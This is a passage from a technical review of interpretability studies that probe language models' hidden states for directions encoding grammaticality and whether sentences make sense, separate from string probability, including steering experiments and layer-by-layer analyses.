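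The English-trained probe also worked to some extent in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, which a probe that had only memorised English words could not have done. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 for Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability. For Russian sentences it was 0.65, compared with 0.47 for probability, which is slightly worse than guessing. The exception was Dutch minimal pairs, where probability beat the probe in all four models tested, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, perhaps because these models saw far more English in training.

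Wang and colleagues also tried to locate the signal. They fitted a probe to the hidden states of all layers at once, with a penalty that forces most of its weights to zero, and then trained a new probe on only the remaining entries. With about ten entries, 0.01% of the total, the new probe still worked well on BLiMP. Probes on randomly chosen entries also did better than chance, but they fell further behind as the number of entries shrank. Information about grammar is therefore spread widely through the model, with a few entries carrying an unusually large share. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses those ten entries.

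The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probability, at 0.09 to 0.47 across models and benchmarks, and adding log-probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe. However, a linear regression on the last token's hidden state explained 51% to 68% of the variation in average log-probability. The hidden state therefore contains information about both probability and grammar, and a suitable direction in it mostly tracks grammar.

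### A direction from averages alone

A logistic probe adjusts thousands of weights to fit its labels, so some of its success may come from the fitting. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used the simpler difference vector between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They took hidden states from the final layer without searching for a better one. The 25 models they tested ranged from 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

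Li and Kim built the vector from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, which cover many kinds of error. They tested it as a probe on each of the 67 BLiMP datasets and counted it as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points. The number of successes ranged from 9 datasets (13.4%) in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, to 63 (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B. In every model except Pythia-14m, the probe succeeded on at least 27 datasets.

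A probe can meet this definition of success with modest accuracy. In the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes classified 66.6% of sentences correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim compared how often a probe and probability each gave the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair the higher score. The probe was up to 13.4 points worse in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. Wang and colleagues tested no models with fewer than a billion parameters, so their more favourable results may not apply to small models.

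Li and Kim also looked at when the signal appears. In "The kettles was boiling", nothing is wrong until "was". Probes fitted to the token just before such a word picked up nothing beyond noise, while those fitted to the word itself often succeeded. This is a useful check because a probe that relied on an accidental difference between the two sets of sentences might have succeeded before the error appeared.

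The direction also carries over between kinds of error. Li and Kim trained probes on one BLiMP dataset at a time and tested them on the others. For example, a probe trained on verb agreement could be tested on errors in the use of "any". Excluding tests within the same broad kind of error lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a kind than across kinds, so part of what each probe learned was specific to the kind of error it was trained on.

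Transfer between languages varied more. Probes fitted to English were tested on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In the two Llama models, they performed nearly as well as probes fitted within each language, but in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they performed much worse. Some models therefore have a direction that works across languages, which others largely lack.

### Reversing the link with probability

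Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so a difference vector could be separating sentences by probability instead of grammaticality. Li and Kim tested this by fitting the vector to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. The grammatical set contained sentences like "The walruses are in the piano", and the ungrammatical set contained sentences like "The dogs is in the garden". A vector that followed probability would then point toward less probable sentences, which are more often ungrammatical.

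Accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in one it rose by 6.12. A 3-point drop is more serious for a probe with 67% accuracy than for one with 95%, because it removes about a fifth of the weaker probe's margin over guessing. Even so, a probe that depended mainly on probability would have lost its whole margin. The smallest models were less stable, and their probes more often went from succeeding to failing.

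Plausibility needed a separate test. The SCaMP benchmark has each grammatical contrast in a sensible and a senseless version, along these lines:

| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The baker slices the bread. | The baker slice the bread. |
| Senseless | The baker slices the silence. | The baker slice the silence. |

Li and Kim found that a difference vector fitted to the sensible sentences in the top row was almost as accurate on the senseless ones in the bottom row. Accuracy was 1.06 points lower on average and at most 4.34 points lower in any model. About 90% of the probes that succeeded on sensible sentences also succeeded on the matching senseless ones. A vector that measured overall acceptability should have done badly on the bottom row, so grammaticality can be read from the hidden states even when a sentence makes no sense. English speakers can likewise recognize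 "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical.

Li and Kim then tried the grammar probes on 26 datasets that did not test grammar. Some compared probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events from *Shades of Zero*. Others compared true statements with false ones, or sentences that people had rated high or low on properties such as how easy they are to picture. Grammar probes succeeded on 11.2% of these datasets, and probes fitted to these datasets succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar datasets. Probes fitted to one grammar dataset and tested on another succeeded 55.9% of the time.

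The overlap is small and comes mostly from a few datasets. Ungrammatical sentences and sentences with other faults may share a weak signal, something like general acceptability. A grammar probe that relied on that signal would still appear to detect grammar in most tests.

### Removing a shared direction

To see how much the grammar probes depended on this signal, Li and Kim subtracted it. Let $\theta$ be the difference vector for grammaticality and $\phi$ the difference vector for another property, such as plausibility. The part of $\theta$ that lies along $\phi$ is its projection, and subtracting it leaves a vector at right angles to $\phi$:

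$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\, \phi$$

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose the grammar vector is $\theta = (3, 1)$ and the acceptability vector is $\phi = (1, 2)$. Their dot product is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$, and the squared length of $\phi$ is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The fraction is therefore 1, and

$$\theta_\phi = (3, 1) - 1 \times (1, 2) = (2, -1)$$

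The dot product of $(2, -1)$ and $(1, 2)$ is zero, so movement along $\phi$ doesn't change the new grammar score. If making a sentence implausible moves its hidden state by $(-1, -2)$, the old score falls by 5 and the new one stays the same. If a grammatical error moves the hidden state by $(-3, -1)$, the old score falls by 10 and the new one by 5. The new probe still detects the error, though with a smaller margin. If the original grammar vector had been $(2, 4)$, which points the same way as $\phi$, the subtraction would have left $(0, 0)$ and the probe would have given every sentence the same score.

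Li and Kim first set $\phi$ to the average of the 26 vectors for other properties. In case averaging had diluted a strong overlap, they then used the single vector most similar to $\theta$. With either choice, the probes detected grammaticality about as well as before. As a control, Li and Kim subtracted an average of 26 vectors from other grammar probes, which reduced performance to roughly chance. Subtraction can therefore make a probe fail when it removes the relevant direction. As in the probability test, performance fell most in small models.

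This is good evidence that the grammar probes don't depend on a general signal of acceptability, at least in the larger models. But the method subtracts only the chosen vectors, so it leaves in place any kind of oddness that a difference of averages doesn't capture.

### One detector or many

A direction that works for many kinds of grammatical error suggests that the model has a general detector that responds whenever a sentence breaks a rule. But many narrow detectors could produce the same result if their outputs happened to add up along one direction.

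In *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, Wu and Ettinger (2021) looked for a general error signal in an earlier generation of models. They trained classifiers on one kind of disrupted sentence and tested them on others. Of the five language models, only the transformers BERT and RoBERTa showed clear transfer between kinds. Cues about word position accounted for part of this transfer, and Wu and Ettinger could not rule out that the classifiers were responding to low probability.

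One of the disruptions swapped subject and object, producing sentences such as "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man", which is grammatical but absurd. In BERT and RoBERTa, classifiers trained on word-order errors also did better than chance on these sentences. The classifiers may therefore have been detecting oddness of any kind, including implausible meaning.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used sparse autoencoders to search for individual features that detect grammatical violations. They wanted to find the part of a model that corresponds to $g$, the variable for grammaticality in Hu, Wilcox and colleagues' account of string probability. They subtracted each feature's average activation on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP from its average on the ungrammatical ones, and took the features with the largest differences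 as candidate detectors. They then switched the candidates off and measured how the sentences' probabilities changed.

A true detector should lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences, so switching it off should have three effects:

- Ungrammatical sentences become more probable than they do after switching off random features.
- Grammatical sentences keep almost the same probability.
- The change favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones.

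Hardy and Padó tested six models, with up to nine billion parameters, on 13 broad kinds of error. Switching off candidate features raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences, as expected, for between 6 and 13 kinds of error, depending on the model, but it usually changed the probability of grammatical sentences too. In GPT-2, switching off 15 candidate features for subject-verb agreement raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23, so those features evidently affect the probability the model assigns to text in general. Only one kind of error in one model, GPT-2, met all three conditions in the same layer, and no feature worked for every kind of error.

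This is evidence against a single, separate detector, but not against the direction that Li and Kim found, because a direction can be the sum of many features that each also do something else. Hardy and Padó suggest other explanations: their score may have picked the wrong features, the autoencoders may have absorbed the right features into other features, or the detector may be spread over several layers.

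Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found the 1% of hidden-state entries that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of the 67 BLiMP contrasts. No entry in any of their seven models was in the top 1% for all 67 contrasts, although one in Gemma-3-4B was for 52. Different kinds of agreement, such as "these dogs" and "the dogs bark", shared 15% to 23% of their top entries, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other contrasts. Agreement therefore seems to be a real category inside these models, unlike several of the other categories linguists use.

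In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested which components of the models carry syntactic information. They copied one component's activity from a sentence into a nearly identical one and measured how the prediction of the next word changed. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" is already the object of "liked", so another object can't follow. Across seven constructions of this type, the models relied on the same few attention heads. For words such as "any", which need a "no", an "if" or something similar earlier in the sentence, they found no common mechanism.

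The evidence best fits several mechanisms, some shared by related grammatical rules, whose results partly converge on a common direction by the end of the sentence. None of these experiments traced that convergence, so it is an inference from separate studies. Failing to find a single "nonsense feature" would therefore not rule out a usable direction for coherence.

### From grammar to coherence

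The grammaticality direction passes the readout test and, in models above about a billion parameters, does well on the independence test. The evidence on intervention is weaker. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Kim changed a model's hidden states along the direction they found, so their experiments don't show that the model uses it.

Related work offers some evidence that models use this kind of grammatical information. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the most responsive entries to zero, the models' accuracy on BLiMP pairs fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random entries. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B but only 0.8 in the DeepSeek model. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that adding a direction for a verb's tense or aspect can change the verbs in the text a model then generates. The side effects included changes of topic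 and garbled output, so even a feature as narrow as tense was hard to change in isolation.

Other results show why an accurate probe can't replace such experiments. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) fitted probes that recover the grammatical links between words, such as the link from a verb to its subject. If models relied on the information these probes recover, those with better probe results should have chosen the grammatical sentence in BLiMP pairs more often. Across 32 models, probe accuracy explained at most about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. These probes recover sentence structure rather than grammaticality, so the result is a reason for caution about probes in general but doesn't directly test the new direction.

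The grammar results show that part of fluency has a direction largely separate from plausibility. Wang and colleagues' probe did poorly on plausibility pairs, which suggests that any information about coherence lies mostly along other directions. These results don't show that coherence has its own direction, or that such a direction would be equally separate from grammar.

Another limit of Li and Kim's subtraction is that it shows grammar remains readable after plausibility, truth and similar properties are removed, but not that those properties remain readable after grammar is removed. With the vectors from the example, removing $(3, 1)$ from $(1, 2)$ leaves $(-0.5, 1.5)$, so the geometry allows a separate direction for sense. Tests on sentences are needed to show whether the remainder still distinguishes sense from nonsense. A direction for coherence would also have to be independent of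 other aspects of fluency, such as how easy a grammatical sentence is to read.

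## An internal direction for whether a sentence makes sense

A language model can assign a higher probability to nonsense that stays on topic than to a sensible sentence, but its hidden states might still distinguish the two. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this distinction with difference vectors, which Li and Kim applied to grammar. It built one vector for each pair of categories in *Shades of Zero*, which divides events into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable (semantically anomalous). It used these vectors to classify sentences from other experiments.

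### Building the vectors from minimal pairs

*Shades of Zero* gives each phrase an ending for every category, so its sentences form minimal pairs. "Someone built a bridge out of steel" is probable, and "Someone built a bridge out of soup" is impossible. For each pair, Lepori and colleagues subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the final full stop from the other's, then averaged the differences over all the pairs. Because the sentences in a pair share a topic, its contribution largely cancels out, which leaves whatever consistently separates probable sentences from impossible ones.

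To classify a new pair, the researchers took the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with the vector and counted the sentence with the larger product as more probable. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. To choose a layer for each vector, they built the vector at each layer from four-fifths of the *Shades of Zero* pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. They then rebuilt the vector at the best layer from all the pairs and tested it on other datasets.

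Lepori and colleagues compared the vectors with three baselines: string probability, random directions, and principal components, which are the directions along which the hidden states of ordinary Wikipedia sentences vary most. For each pair of categories, they picked the best of the first three components at any layer, to see whether a prominent direction with no special connection to sense would do as well.

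### Nonsense of a different kind

The inconceivable sentences in *Shades of Zero* all put an abstract noun where a physical thing belongs, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". A vector built from them might therefore detect only misplaced abstract nouns. In two of the test sets, a lifeless object instead does something only a living being can do. Michaelov and colleagues' hardest pairs come from one of these sets, and include "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence with "traveler". The version with "microscope" makes no sense even though the word fits the topic, whereas a traveler could fund research despite being off topic. Kauf and colleagues' set includes "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". They called the second sentence impossible, but Lepori and colleagues count it as inconceivable. A third set, by Goulding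 and colleagues (2024), has events that break the laws of biology instead of physics, such as being born with two wings.

In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat probability on every comparison these sets allow, sometimes by a wide margin. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* reports about 85% accuracy even in distinguishing improbable from impossible events, which are among the hardest to separate.

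The microscope pairs are the most informative, because Michaelov and colleagues had found that probability performed at or below chance on them. The difference vectors and the principal components both separated these pairs reliably. On the pairs with reordered words, the difference vectors and probability did best and the principal components did worse. Only the difference vectors did well on both sets, which is hard to explain by topic or vocabulary alone. But the success of the principal components means that the microscope pairs are easier to separate inside the models than the probability results suggested.

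None of the test sets contains both impossible events, which break the laws of nature, and inconceivable events, which make no sense at all. The experiment therefore did not test whether the vectors distinguish the two on new material.

The six models with fewer than two billion parameters gave mixed results. Their vectors were less accurate on every comparison, and probability separated probable events from inconceivable ones better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues conclude that no single direction in these models reliably covers both misplaced abstract nouns and lifeless objects acting as if alive. The larger models seem to have a more general direction, although two billion parameters is only where this set of models happens to divide.

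### Which distinctions appear first

Lepori and colleagues then asked when each distinction becomes readable. They compared models of different sizes, layers within each larger model, and successive training snapshots of OLMo-2-7B. The order was the same in all three comparisons:

1. Inconceivable events separate from the other categories.
2. Probable events separate from impossible ones.
3. Probable events separate from improbable ones.
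4. Improbable events separate from impossible ones.

This broadly agrees with what Hu, Sosa and Ullman found in the probabilities of another OLMo model during training. It also resembles child development in one respect, since younger children have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

The early separation of nonsense may not require much understanding, because this analysis used only the *Shades of Zero* sentences, and a model could have separated the inconceivable ones by detecting an abstract noun at the end. The small models' results fit that explanation, since they separated the inconceivable sentences fairly early but their vectors transferred poorly to microscopes and laptops. Lepori and colleagues also suggest that models may first pick up on which kinds of noun usually go with a verb. The late separation of improbable from impossible events is easier to interpret,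 because both involve physical things and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how those things behave.

### Predicting where people disagree

People don't always agree on where an event belongs. "Someone cleaned the floor with a hat" strikes some as unlikely and others as impossible. To see whether the vectors reflect such disagreements, Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by three numbers, its dot products with three of the vectors:

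- probable against improbable
- improbable against impossible
- impossible against inconceivable

They trained a logistic regression to predict from these numbers what share of people would choose each category. For each scenario, they trained it on people's answers to all the others, then predicted how answers to that scenario would divide.

The table shows some of their examples from Gemma-2-9B, with the predicted and actual shares of people who called each event possible.

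| Someone is about to … | Actual share | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from probability hardly vary, and they rate five years without sleep as slightly more possible than five hours. Those from the vectors fall steadily as the feat gets harder, though they overestimate how possible people judged the five years to be. These are selected examples, but across three sets of human answers, the vectors also generally matched the share of people choosing each category, and how evenly opinion divided, more closely than the baselines did. Part of the advantage over probability could come from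 using three numbers instead of one, but the principal components and random directions also used three and did worse.

When people split evenly over an event, the regression, which had been trained on people's answers, also assigned it about 50%. In Brown University's account, Lepori attributes these percentages to the models themselves. The result shows that the hidden states contain information about how borderline an event is, but not that a model would express the same uncertainty if asked.

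### Sense, concreteness and fluency

A vector named after two categories may measure some other difference between them. To check for this, Lepori and colleagues compared their three vectors with people's ratings of sentences, including 2,000 varied sentences rated for properties such as grammaticality and how easy they are to picture.

Scores on the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was, and much less with anything else. Scores on the improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, ease of picturing, grammaticality and whether the sentence makes sense. Scores on the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with fewer ratings, namely how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it brings to mind physical objects or places.

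Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may separate the impossible from the inconceivable by trying to imagine the event. People can picture someone trying to chill a drink with fire, but not with yesterday. The vector could instead measure how concrete the words are, since all the inconceivable sentences used to build it contain a misplaced abstract noun. In that case it would give a low score to "Honesty matters more than popularity", which is abstract but makes sense. A better test would include both abstract sentences that make sense and concrete ones that don't. "The laptop bought the teacher" is concrete nonsense, but Lepori and colleagues used it only to test other vectors.

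The evidence only partly establishes that the vectors are independent of fluency. They separate sense from nonsense even in pairs where the nonsensical sentence is more probable, so they don't merely follow probability. But the test sentences were all written as normal English, and none resembled the clumsy but sensible sentence about the kettle, so the experiment didn't directly set sense against fluency. The correlation between the improbable–impossible vector and grammaticality suggests some overlap. Li and Kim's results suggest that the overlap is small, since vectors fitted to categories such as these rarely worked on grammar.

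### Steering towards nonsense

In an appendix, Lepori and colleagues test whether the vectors affect what a model writes. They wrote 30 openings, such as "Someone protected the garden with a", for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B to continue. While a model generated text, they multiplied one of the difference vectors by five and added it to every token's hidden state at the relevant layer. The vectors pointed from probable events towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable ones. For each opening, they took the five most likely next tokens and let the model extend each by four more tokens. They then cut off each continuation where a full stop was most probable.

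Some of the results look convincing. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B completed a sentence about protecting the garden with fences and a net. Steering towards the improbable produced a giant inflatable, towards the impossible a song and a cloud, and towards the inconceivable a smile. Other completions were fragments or missed the target. When Llama-3.2-3B was steered towards the impossible, it completed a sentence about treating a wound with "Japanese" and "real-life". When it was steered towards the inconceivable, it still gave an ordinary completion, in which a ball was hit with a bat.

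Lepori and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how surprising the first five tokens were to the same model without steering. Average surprisal was lowest without steering and rose as they steered towards improbable, then impossible, then inconceivable events. The surprisal of the *Shades of Zero* sentences rose in the same order.

This is weak evidence that the vectors control whether the text makes sense, because garbled output is surprising too. The appendix reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of the rise comes from disruption alone. The vectors may also differ in length, so multiplying each by five may not push the model equally hard. If the vector towards inconceivable events is the longest, it could raise surprisal most for that reason. The continuations were also not sorted into categories by people who didn't know which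 vector had produced them. The examples suggest that the vectors affect the type of event as well as the amount of disruption, but the measurements can't separate the two.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for building steering vectors. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the differences within each training pair pointed in similar directions. Measuring how similar these directions are across the bridge, drink and cake pairs would therefore be a useful check on the vectors for sense.

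*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) shows what stronger evidence would look like, using a related kind of nonsense: maths and coding questions that have no valid answer. One question is about the result of a Python command that checks whether the number 1 starts with the character "1". The command fails with a type error because numbers have no first character. Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest that people encounter this kind of failure in inconceivable sentences.

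Du and Hu removed the 100 directions along which answerable questions varied most, then built a difference vector between answerable and unanswerable questions. This vector separated the two kinds of question with an average AUC of 0.939 across 11 models, compared with 0.907 without the removal. Models often answered the unanswerable questions anyway, so they did not always use this information.

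Du and Hu then steered four models by adding or subtracting the vector at four strengths, and compared the results with those of random directions. In Mistral-7B, adding the vector made the model treat more of the valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions it had previously flagged as invalid. These changes were 33 to 44 percentage points more frequent than with random directions. For valid coding questions, the share that changed rose with steering strength, from 2.1% at the two lowest settings to 12.5% and then 35.4%.

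Results were less consistent in the other models. Steering worked in both directions on code in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B, but failed in both directions on maths in Qwen3-14B. Stronger steering often garbled the output. Even so, comparing against random directions, reversing the sign and varying the strength give much better evidence of a causal effect than average surprisal does. Nobody has yet applied all three tests to the vectors for implausible and anomalous events.

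### Contradiction and paradox

A statement can also fail to make sense because it contradicts itself. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, explored this in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model. Lee chose 17 cases, mostly well-known philosophical puzzles such as the square circle and the barber who shaves only those who don't shave themselves. Lee wrote five prompts for each case: the original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. For "This sentence is false", the control was "The previous sentence is false".

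Lee asked the model to label each of the 85 statements as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined (an open question that involves no contradiction). The model chose the expected label 55.3% of the time. It called 58 of the statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent controls and half of the 24 contradictions. Accuracy rises to 82.4% if the three labels other than "coherent" are merged into one, but calling every statement incoherent would have scored 80%, because 68 of the 85 belong to the merged class. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was only 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5.

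Lee also fitted linear probes to the hidden state just before the model began its answer, and held out whole families for testing. Balanced accuracy started at 0.50 before the first layer, peaked at 0.79 at layer 18 of 34 and ended at 0.76. Probes that used only the number of tokens or the words and letter sequences in the statements reached at most 0.54. The hidden states therefore seem to contain more information about coherence than the model's labels did, though part of the gap may come from the model's tendency to answer "paradox".

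The coherent statements are all controls, however, and the incoherent ones are not, so the probe might be detecting some other consistent difference, such as the controls sounding less like philosophical puzzles. "A square is drawn inside a circle" is an everyday remark, while its counterpart describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle "in the same geometric respect". The weak results from counting words make a simple difference in vocabulary unlikely, but they don't rule out a difference in style. Lee's significance test doesn't rule it out either, because it shuffled the labels within each family, and a probe that detected a consistent difference in style would also do better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. Lee acknowledges the confound and proposes pairs of statements that balance the two roles.

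The labels are also questionable. Lee counts the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced one by one, as not coherent, although such a ship is possible and the example raises a question about identity. The probe may therefore have learned to detect puzzles in general.

Lee also looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active for one label than for the others. One was active on 9% of the paradoxes and on no other statements, and another on 25% of the paradoxes and 6% to 8% of each other kind of statement. Lee used the same 85 statements to choose and examine these features, so they are only candidates. The model's errors fit a vaguer signal that a statement resists an ordinary reading for any reason, and Lee doesn't claim to have found a single concept of impossibility.

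### One direction or several

If a model represented sense along a single direction, the mean hidden states of the four *Shades of Zero* categories would lie roughly on a line, from probable at one end to inconceivable at the other. At any one layer, the vector between the two ends is exactly the sum of the steps between neighbouring categories:

$$v_{\text{prob–inc}} = v_{\text{prob–improb}} + v_{\text{improb–imposs}} + v_{\text{imposs–inc}}$$

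The six vectors between pairs of categories can therefore contain at most three independent directions. If all the steps point the same way, they contain only one.

The evidence favours more than one direction. When Lepori and colleagues dropped any of the three steps from their regression, it predicted significantly less well how people divide among the four categories, so each step carried information that the others lacked. For simpler judgements, such as possible or impossible, dropping a step made no significant difference. The three steps also correlated with different human ratings. Something like a general scale of sense may be enough for a yes-or-no judgement, but finer distinctions need further directions.

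Du and Hu's results also show partial overlap. Their vector for unanswerable questions also detected questions with a false premise, such as why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen, but the AUC ranged from 0.59, not far above guessing, to 0.90. The vector separated impossible from possible questions with an AUC of 0.96 but hard from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61, so difficulty did not explain it. Adding the vector had a weaker effect in tests where questions were unanswerable because a passage lacked the necessary information. There, it shifted the models towards rejecting answerable questions by only 4 to 24 percentage points more than random directions did.

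Models may represent whether a sentence makes sense in a similar way to whether it is grammatical. Li and Kim's direction works for many kinds of grammatical error, although Hardy and Padó found no feature shared by all of them. Separate mechanisms for physics, word meaning and logic could also partly converge on a common direction. Hardy and Padó suggest extending their kind of test to semantic anomalies, which would show whether individual features detect them.

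Because the overlap is partial, a coherence probe trained on sentences about soup bridges may also work on sentences about laptops that buy teachers but miss a square circle. Training the probe on several kinds of failure and testing it on another kind would show how general it is. The test should include contradictions between sentences, such as one saying that Marta has no siblings and another saying that her brother meets her at the station. Each sentence makes sense on its own, so a direction for implausible events may not capture the conflict.

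## Whether form and meaning occupy different layers and subspaces

A transformer revises its hidden states layer by layer, so it could work out grammar in its early layers and meaning in its later ones. It could also keep the two in different parts of the same hidden state. Either arrangement would help someone who wants to read coherence from a model without also picking up fluency. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) looked for a separation by layer in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three 12-layer models.

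### Grammar early, sense later

These models output word probabilities only after the last layer, so Li and colleagues needed another way to measure oddness in the layers before it. They ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through each model and fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the tokens' hidden states at each layer. The score of a token in a new sentence is its negative log-density under that curve:

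$$G = -\log p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2} d^2 + c, \qquad d^2 = (y - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y - \mu)$$

Here $y$ is the token's hidden state, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary hidden states, and $c$ is the same for every token at a given layer. The distance $d$ accounts for how much hidden states usually vary in each direction. A token 3 units from the mean scores high if ordinary tokens vary by 0.5 in that direction, but not if they vary by 10. Li and colleagues call this score surprisal, although it measures how unusual a hidden state is rather than how improbable a word is. In the lowest layers, it mainly tracked how rare each word was.

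They added up the scores in each sentence and compared 12 sets of sentence pairs, in which one sentence has a fault and the other doesn't. For each set, they divided the average rise in the score by the standard deviation of the rise, which puts sets of different kinds on one scale. In RoBERTa, the faults appeared at different depths:

| Kind of fault | Sets | Example | Layers where the score rose |
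|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical error | 3 | The cats won't eating the food that Mary gives them. | from 3 or 4 |
| Semantic anomaly | 5 | The cats won't bake the food that Mary gives them. | mostly from 9 |
| Implausible event | 4 | Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime. | none |

This order has exceptions. One set of semantic anomalies, such as "The pilot amazed the airplane after the intense class", raised the score as early as the grammatical errors did. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical errors raised it. Li and colleagues therefore leave open whether the division is between grammar and meaning or somewhere else.

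The lack of any response to implausible events probably reflects the method more than the models. When Li and colleagues masked the critical word, such as "defendants" or "sheriffs", RoBERTa gave the typical word a higher probability in 94% of these pairs, so the model contained the relevant information. The Gaussian score was correct in only 49%. It detects hidden states that lie far from most others, and "sheriffs" is an ordinary noun in an ordinary position. Its hidden state could lie well within the usual range and still differ from that of "defendants" in a consistent direction. A probe trained on labelled examples can find such a direction, as Kauf and colleagues' probes did for implausible events.

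### Does grammar really come first?

Later work used labelled probes on larger models. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) fitted logistic probes to the last token's hidden state in the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, all with seven or eight billion parameters. They used BLiMP for grammar and, for meaning, pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture", where the second sentence is false. They recorded the layer at which each probe first reached 95% of its best score. In all six models, this layer generally came later for meaning than for grammar, and the probes for meaning had lower scores.

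As a control, He et al. gave each sentence a random vector, trained the same probe on those vectors, and lowered the real score if this probe scored above 0.5. A real score of 0.90 and a random score of 0.55 would give a corrected score of 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81. The correction removes any success that comes from recognising individual sentences, but not success that comes from recognising words, because two sentences about whisks get unrelated random vectors.

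The comparison also confounds meaning with difficulty. Another of He and colleagues' examples, "Mice was hurting a waiter", has its error in two neighbouring words, while rejecting the sentence about the cup takes some knowledge of kitchen tools. Meaning might settle later because it differs from grammar, or because these particular questions are harder and depend on facts. A fairer test would match grammatical errors and semantic anomalies on how well probes eventually detect them and on the distance between the clashing words.

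Other studies place grammar deeper in the network. Wang and colleagues found that their grammaticality probes generally worked best in the middle layers. Hardy and Padó tested sparse autoencoders at four depths in each model. For every kind of grammatical error in GPT-2, the layer that met most of their conditions was layer 7 or 10 of 12. Nonsense can also become detectable fairly early, since Lepori and colleagues found that inconceivable events separate from other events before finer distinctions of plausibility emerge.

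The studies disagree partly because they define "early" differently. Li and colleagues looked for the first sign of a fault, He and colleagues for the point where a probe nearly reaches its best score, and Wang and colleagues for the best layer. All three results would fit if grammatical information appeared in layer 4 and became clearer until layer 15. The evidence suggests that grammar tends to become readable before meaning, but the two overlap widely, and it doesn't show that choosing a late enough layer would let someone read coherence alone.

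### One number per sentence

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, asked at what depth a model registers a semantic anomaly, which in the brain is associated with the N400 response. They tested Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers, on 1,520 sentences built from a template. Half were sensible, such as "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half ended in an anomaly, such as "The baker near the school bakes sunlight".

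For each layer, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou averaged every entry of every token's hidden state to get one number per sentence, then trained a logistic classifier on that number alone. The classifier did better than chance only in layers 18 to 30, and its AUC peaked at a modest 0.723 in layer 22. They compare this late signal to accounts of human reading in which people evaluate meaning only after some analysis of structure.

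A classifier that sees only an average can easily miss a signal in the early layers. If an anomaly changes two entries of a hidden state from (2, 2) to (5, −1), a linear probe would detect the change, but their average is still 2. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also tried the median, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape, with no reliable improvement. These have the same weakness, since shuffling the entries of the hidden states would not change them. Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal further, because the hidden states for "The baker near the school bakes" are the same whichever word comes next, so only those for the last few tokens can differ.

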